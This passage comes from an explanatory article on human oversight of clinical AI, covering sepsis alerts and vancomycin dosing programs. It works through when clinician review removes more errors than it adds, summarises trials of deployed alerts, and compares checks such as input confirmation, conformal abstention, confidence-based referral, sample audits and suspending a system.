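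*SMART* (2026), a proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives example rules for a hospital. The hospital would review calibration and the AUROC for groups of patients every quarter, and revalidate the model if the AUROC fell below 0.72 or the frequency of the outcome shifted by more than 10%. If the 10% is a relative change, a hospital with 3,000 stays a quarter and a 3% sepsis rate would exceed it by chance in roughly one quarter out of three. The AUROC could also fall below 0.72 because the alert was working.

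### What clinicians should hear about a change

Clinicians can't count on hearing that a system's logic has changed. The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers describe changes made under a plan in the device's labelling, but a nurse on the night shift is unlikely to read it. The Oregon hospital had a system for announcing changes to its electronic records, but staff still missed all four malfunctions. The people who tidied the drug list probably didn't know that an alert depended on it, so they had no reason to warn anyone.

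When a hospital does plan a change, "the sepsis model has been updated to improve performance" gives a nurse nothing to act on. A more useful notice might read like this (all the details are invented):

> From 3 March, the sepsis alert uses a model refitted to last year's patients. The cutoff moves from 30 to 24, so new scores aren't comparable with old ones. On February's 2,500 patients, the new version would have raised 280 alerts instead of 310. Of 80 patients with sepsis, both versions flagged 44, only the new one flagged 9, and only the old one flagged 6. Five of those 6 had no blood results yet, so the lack of an alert isn't reassuring in patients who are waiting for tests. Clinicians can report missed cases to the sepsis team, which can restore the old version within an hour.

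Counting the patients whom only one version flagged is more informative than comparing the two versions' sensitivities. The totals, 50 cases caught by the old version and 53 by the new one, suggest a small improvement but don't show that 6 patients would have lost their alert. Doctors also need to know whether the data team refitted the model on patients they had treated because of the old alert, since a lower score might then reflect the success of that treatment.

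The hospital should also store the model version and cutoff with every score. If a patient deteriorates after an update, investigators can then run the old and new versions on the same record to find out whether the change prevented an alert.

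## Which human checks improve results in practice

Stored scores help investigators explain an error after a patient has deteriorated. Most hospitals rely on a clinician to catch errors before then. The clinician reads the recommendation and can overrule it, but will sometimes overrule one that was right.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A clinician reviews them all, catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 900 right ones. She removes 40 errors but adds 45, so patients are exposed to 105 errors instead of 100.

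Call the program's error rate e, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches c, and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns w. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w, or equivalently c ÷ w > (1 − e) ÷ e

In the example, c ÷ w is 8 and would have to be more than 9. The requirement gets much stricter as programs improve.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | c ÷ w must be more than |
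|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A doctor whose checks improve a mediocre program's results can, with the same skill, make a very good program's results worse. If a program is right 99.9% of the time and the doctor catches half its errors, the checks add more errors than they remove once the doctor overturns more than about 1 in 2,000 correct recommendations.

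The formula assumes that every recommendation is either right or wrong, that the reviewer replaces each error she catches with the right answer, and that her time has no other use. Most importantly, it assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If the 40 errors she removes are vancomycin overdoses, and each would have done five times as much harm as one of the slightly low doses she causes, her review prevents much more harm than it causes. But if she spares 40 patients an unnecessary blood test and dismisses 45 correct sepsis alerts, her review is much worse than the error count suggests.

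A reviewer with information the program lacks can do far better. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations are vancomycin doses based on incorrect dose times in the chart. A pharmacist asks the ward when each dose was given, corrects the record and runs the program again. She fixes 27 of the 30, but she mishears one dose time and makes one of the 900 correct recommendations wrong. She catches 27% of the errors, a smaller share than the first reviewer, but c ÷ w is 243, and the number of wrong recommendations falls from 100 to 74.

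Few studies report both c and w. In the simulated intensive-care ward described earlier, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, a ratio of 2.9. If stopping a safe recommendation always led to a wrong dose, their review would reduce errors only for a program that was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Stopping safe recommendations probably did less harm than this assumes, since a physician's own dose may also be safe.

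### Teams compared with the better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. Emanuel and colleagues cite this meta-analysis in favour of autonomous AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. For choices between fixed options, which include most diagnoses, this shortfall was 0.27.

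As Emanuel and colleagues point out, the result depended on who was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was. One group of researchers showed both patterns using the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
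| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI made 270 errors per 1,000 cases, so c ÷ w had to be more than 2.7 for human checks to reduce errors. People raised the errors to 310 with the hotel reviews but cut them to 100 with the birds, where they must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, but the experiments didn't test that directly.

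The same researchers have since automated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The October run covers 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are more relevant to a sepsis score.

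In the newer studies, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments might explain this association. In the 2024 analysis, more than 95% of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance. The pharmacist who asks about dose times is dividing the work. Most of these experiments instead tested something closer to a pharmacist judging whether a finished dose seems right, and the results were disappointing.

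### Override rates and lost skills

A hospital can easily count how often staff reject or ignore advice, but the count alone means little. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

Suppose staff received 1,000 alerts, of which 150 were correct, and acknowledged 130 (the totals are invented). They would have acknowledged 130 correct alerts and missed 20 if they chose perfectly, but acknowledged only about 20 and missed about 130 if they chose at random. The override rate is 87% in both cases. To tell good overrides from bad ones, a hospital has to sample both dismissed and accepted alerts and find out what happened to the patients. It also has to check what staff did, because a nurse can close an alert and still call a doctor.

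The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that staff may stop looking for mistakes when a program is reliable.

Clinicians who regularly use AI may lose the ability to catch its errors. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, cites a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When they worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed, and finding a growth on a video is a different skill from questioning a risk score.

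A modest loss of skill can make a reviewer add more errors than she removes. If a program is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors and overturns 5% of the correct outputs removes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and adds 45. If she later catches only 40% of the errors, she removes 40 and still adds 45. Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians handle a minimum number of cases without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand, and that hospitals measure their performance on those cases. British graders who screen for diabetic eye disease already take regular tests of this kind, but most doctors face none after their specialty exams.

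### What happened when hospitals used sepsis alerts

Studies of deployed alerts can show whether patients did better, but there are few of them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that measured what happened after clinicians began receiving alerts.

TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss its sepsis alerts. It monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

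Nobody assigned confirmation at random, so we cannot conclude that it saved lives. Suppose 1,000 patients with alerts arrive on quiet shifts, when 12% die, and 1,000 on busy shifts, when 18% die because everything takes longer. Staff confirm 70% of alerts on quiet shifts and 30% on busy ones. Even if confirming an alert has no effect, 13.8% of patients with a confirmed alert will die, compared with 16.2% of the others. Adjusting for the patients' illness would not remove that 2.4-point gap, because it comes from the shift. Clinicians may also confirm fastest when the symptoms are obvious, and those patients are likely to get prompt treatment anyway.

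COMPOSER, a sepsis model at two emergency departments in San Diego, sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the alert began with 1,152 in the 145 days after. Mortality after the alert began was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without it, based on earlier trends and the mix of patients. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 extra survivors.

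Actual mortality before the alert was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction may be right, but there was no department without the alert to check it against. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a similar case, in which another alert seemed to reduce deaths in a before-and-after comparison, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect once researchers used a control group.

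Nurses' handling of COMPOSER's sepsis alerts is encouraging. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, closed only about 6% without responding, and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half. For a typical 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours when the nurse chose that response and 14.5 hours when the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". But nurses presumably called doctors about the patients who looked most infected, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the calls. The study also left out patients without sepsis, so it can't show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics or how many false alarms the nurses stopped.

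Randomised trials deal with the problem of busy shifts and changing patients. The results so far are mixed:

| Alert | Patients | Result with the alert and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis flag plus automatic message to a pharmacist, one emergency department | 598 with sepsis | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 and 3.0 hours; median days alive and out of hospital, of 28, 24.1 and 22.5 |
| Machine-learning alert, one Thai hospital | 574 with sepsis | Antibiotics within an hour 68.4% and 60.1%; median time 46 and 50 minutes |
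| SCREEN, wards in five Saudi hospitals | 60,055 on the wards | Risk of death in hospital within 90 days about 15% lower |

The figures for the two smaller trials come from *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The SCREEN trial switched the alert on in different wards at different times, in random order. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients with an alert were also more likely to have a lactate test and intravenous fluids. Another randomised trial, by Scott and colleagues, found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

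SCREEN is the largest of these trials and found the clearest effect on deaths. Its alert used a simple score that a nurse can check in seconds, with one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The trial shows that an alert can save lives using a calculation that clinicians can follow. Whether simple alerts work better than complex ones is still unknown, because no trial compared SCREEN's score with a complex model.

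None of these studies can isolate the effect of the human check. The TREWS study compared confirmed alerts with unconfirmed ones but did not randomise which alerts were confirmed. The others compared care with an alert to care without one. To measure the effect of confirmation, a trial would have to send every alert straight to a treatment team in some wards and have a nurse screen alerts first in others. In the trial of Epic's flag, the pharmacist may have mattered more than the flag. The same uncertainty exists outside sepsis. In a randomised trial of alerts based on heart tracings, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, 0.2% of high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with the alert and 2.4% without it. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, but the researchers could not say exactly how the alert prevented deaths.

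### Confirming inputs and adding facts

The case for individual checks therefore has to rest mostly on how they work and on smaller experiments. Confirming the inputs looks like the most useful check for the time it takes. A pharmacist can ask about dose times in a minute or two, and each correction is based on a fact that someone can look up rather than a feeling that the dose is wrong, so w stays low. The check finds nothing if the inputs are right but the model is poor. It also becomes a formality if users must confirm every input every time. A program could instead require confirmation of only the one or two values that would change the dose most.

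Adding facts that are missing from the record takes more judgement. A nurse who selects "No Infection Suspected" may have information that COMPOSER lacks, such as that the fever began during a blood transfusion, or she may simply doubt the alert. If nurses also had to enter the fact behind their choice, a colleague could check it, and the hospital could learn which facts its model should include. Nurses would need the list of inputs to avoid counting a fact the model has already used, as with the confused patient discussed earlier. But typing a reason takes time, and staff who receive many alerts will soon start entering whichever reason is quickest.

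### Deciding before looking

Clinicians can also record their own judgement before they see the program's. A pharmacist who has already written down 1,500 mg will notice a recommendation of 3,000 mg, but might have found reasons for it if they had seen it first. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which steps like this reduced over-reliance on AI. The participants were recruited online and answered questions about meals, so the effect on clinicians is less certain. Choosing their own doses first may also have helped the physicians in the simulated intensive-care ward.

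Having clinicians record their own answer before they see the program's means making every decision twice. The extra work is reasonable for a vancomycin dose but hard to justify for a routine reminder. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the clinician or the program is wrong. Practitioners estimated probabilities badly in the studies described earlier, so a doctor who writes down 50% and then sees 5% should be asked to find a specific fact that explains the gap before she overrules the program.

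Karraz and Shahin point out a more serious gap. When a program finds nothing, clinicians have no recommendation to pause over and may take the lack of an alert as reassurance. In their example, an AI detects 95% of lung nodules. A radiologist may have to record an independent reading whenever the AI marks something, but the nodules it misses are all in the X-rays it doesn't mark. Karraz and Shahin haven't tested how often clinicians are reassured this way, but the mammography study described earlier found that radiologists detected far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

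A hospital could close part of this gap by asking clinicians for a judgement at fixed times instead of after an alert. For example, a nurse could record whether she is worried about each patient whenever she takes vital signs. If she was worried about a patient with a low score, that would prompt a closer look without anyone having to notice that an alert was missing.

### Programs that decline to answer

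A program can ask for help when a patient is unlike those it learned from. Conformal prediction is one way to do this. The developer sets aside a reference group of past patients and gives each a number for how unusual their data are. The program calculates the same number for a new patient, and then

p = (reference patients at least as unusual + 1) ÷ (all reference patients + 1)

Suppose there are 999 reference patients and 19 are at least as unusual as the new one. Then p is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. If the developer set the limit at 5%, the program gives no score. As long as new patients come from the same population as the reference group, the program will withhold a score from no more than about 5% of them. If that share rises to 15%, the patients or the data have probably changed.

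The method guarantees how often the program turns away ordinary patients, but not that the program is right about everyone else. The method also can't detect a difference that isn't in the data.

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction algorithm, compares a patient's data with two reference groups, one with sepsis and one without, and labels the patient "indeterminate" if the data don't fit either well enough. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on records from two American health systems. Over more than 6 million prediction times, COMPOSER gave no score for about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had no score at any point in the period when it could have warned of the illness.

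In intensive care at the second health system, an ordinary neural network set to the same sensitivity as COMPOSER would have raised about six false alarms an hour in a 20-bed unit, compared with fewer than one for COMPOSER. Some of that improvement may come from how COMPOSER handles missing data rather than from withholding predictions, because the two models differed in both respects.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what a nurse should do with an indeterminate patient. They suggest separating patients with missing data, who may need more laboratory tests, from those whose data are complete but unusual. The worst design would show nothing, because staff would mistake a missing score for a low one. Aviation handles this better because pilots know they must not use an automatic landing system beyond its certified crosswind limit, as Ong and colleagues explain.

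### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A program's answer may also be uncertain even when its training data included similar patients. If only those cases are referred, the reviewer has fewer to read, and the program is wrong in a larger share of them.

Decision2Care is an experimental system that selects tests for emergency patients, makes a diagnosis and suggests treatment. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the system on 546 past admissions to a Boston hospital. The system kept the 269 cases in which its confidence was at least 0.70 and referred the other 277. Of its 71 wrong diagnoses, 67 were among the referred cases.

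The table shows what would happen if the reviewer from the start of this section, who catches 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs, checked different sets of these cases.

| Cases she reviews | Wrong diagnoses | c ÷ w must be more than | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 546 | 71 | 6.7 | 28 | 24 |
| The 277 referred | 67 | 3.1 | 27 | 11 |
| The 269 kept | 4 | 66 | 2 | 13 |

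Reading only the referred cases halves her work and reduces the number of errors by about 16 instead of 5. The real gain would probably be smaller, because uncertain cases tend to be hard for people too. She would also never see the four errors the system made with high confidence.

Confidence is an imperfect guide when the evidence is wrong. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones and reran the cases, Decision2Care appropriately kept only 4.2% of them, but it was wrong on 16% of those. Bao and colleagues add that a hospital would have to test the confidence threshold on its own patients. For a risk score, "uncertain" also has to describe how well supported the estimate is, not how close it is to 50%. An estimate of 5% based on one old blood test may need a great deal more review than a well-supported estimate of 50%, which may need none.

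### Auditing a sample

Reading every output closely is tedious, and people don't do it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left them less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

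An expert who reads 50 cases a month can spend much longer on each. Her review may come too late to help those patients, but she can find recurring mistakes. The sample should include patients with no alert. If the program misses sepsis in 1% of those patients, an audit of 300 of their records has a 95% chance of including at least one missed case. Because that is a lot of reading to find one case, it makes sense to choose more records from patients who later went to intensive care. Auditors can also compare the program's advice, the clinician's decision and the outcome to give the hospital its own estimates of c and w.

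An audit helps patients only if someone acts on it. Some evidence suggests that feedback changes what doctors do. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model reviewed sepsis care and physicians received prompt feedback. Compliance with a national sepsis-care standard was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the AI agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time. Feedback had no significant effect on deaths or intensive-care admissions, though with 301 patients the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Because the AI was auditing the doctors, the trial supports quick feedback in general more than expert audits of software.

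Hospitals can also audit their reviewers. Ong and colleagues suggest simulating AI failures to see whether clinicians notice, and holding unannounced periods without AI once its use is routine. A simulation can measure c directly because the organisers know which outputs are wrong. It should include plenty of correct outputs, or clinicians who reject everything will score well.

### Stopping the system

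When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off. A hospital can likewise switch a dosing program from automatic orders back to suggestions, or pause an alert, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alert in April 2020. This is the only check that stops a fault from affecting the next patient while someone looks for the cause.

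If the estimate for COMPOSER is right, switching that alert off for a month would lead to four or five more deaths. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what evidence justifies a pause, who can order one at 3 a.m. and what staff should do without the alert. Clinicians on one ward will often see the first signs of trouble, but a team with data from the whole hospital can better distinguish a fault from chance. A nurse might be allowed to stop the program for her own patient at once, while the sepsis team decides about everyone else.

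### Matching the check to what the software may do

How much checking a program needs depends on what happens if nobody intervenes. Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, with vancomycin examples as illustrations.

| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Present information | Shows blood levels and the estimated clearance |
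| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend | Suggests 1,450 mg a day |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must approve | Fills in the order for a pharmacist to sign |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval in each case | Changes the dose by up to 15% if kidney function is stable |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt as it goes | Plans doses and blood tests for the whole course of treatment |

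The levels apply to each action in a product's workflow rather than to the whole product. The same program could order an extra blood-level test by itself (A3) but still need a signature for a new dose (A2). This fits the advice in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, that human oversight is most useful before actions with serious or irreversible consequences.

When an action moves from A1 to A2, the pharmacist no longer has to type the dose, so she loses a chance to think about it. Liu and Liu therefore require her approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3 nobody approves the dose at the time, so safety depends on the limits, on audits and on the program declining unusual cases. If those safeguards fail, the hospital should withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it.

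Clinicians need a record of how a decision was reached to give informed approval. At each step, Decision2Care records the question, the available patient data, the probability of every option and the fixed rule that turned those probabilities into an action. In one patient's record, the probability of a blood clot in the lungs was 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can remove a result and rerun the case in seconds to see whether the diagnosis depended on it.

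Bao and colleagues used the record to investigate the four confident errors. In each, the system's confidence had jumped after a single imaging report, and in three the system gave the right diagnosis when they left that report out. In the fourth, the patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system accepted this without ordering the blood tests for pancreatitis. A doctor who saw that sequence could notice the missing tests without knowing anything about the model.

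The record has limits as a check. It shows when a probability changed and which result changed it, but not why the underlying model gave that result so much weight. The system answers an average of 233 questions per case, so a reviewer would need a summary of the few that mattered. The researchers also already knew which four diagnoses were wrong, but a doctor approving an order would not.

Both proposals still need testing on current patients. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether different people assign the same level to an action, how much work the scheme creates, and whether it improves care. Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care only on past records, and nobody has yet measured whether clinicians who read its audit record make better decisions.

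The table lists the checks by who is in a position to carry them out.

| Check | Who can do it | When | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm inputs | Nurse, pharmacist or treating doctor | Before acting on the output | Wrong weights, dose times, sample times or units |
| Add missing facts | Whoever has seen the patient | Before acting on the output | Advice that is wrong because the record is incomplete |
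| Record a judgement first | Treating clinician or pharmacist | Before seeing the output, or at fixed times for every patient | Large errors in advice; missed cases only if the judgement doesn't wait for an alert |
| Decline unfamiliar patients | The program, with a clinician to take over | Before it shows a score | Unusual or missing data, but not differences outside the data |
| Refer uncertain cases | The program, with an experienced clinician to review | Before anyone acts | Errors the program is unsure about, but not confident ones |
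| Audit a sample | Experts who didn't treat the patient | Days or weeks later | Recurring errors, missed cases and bad overrides |
| Suspend or step down | Clinician for one patient; a named hospital team for all | As soon as there is good reason to suspect a fault | None by itself, but it stops a known or suspected error from recurring |
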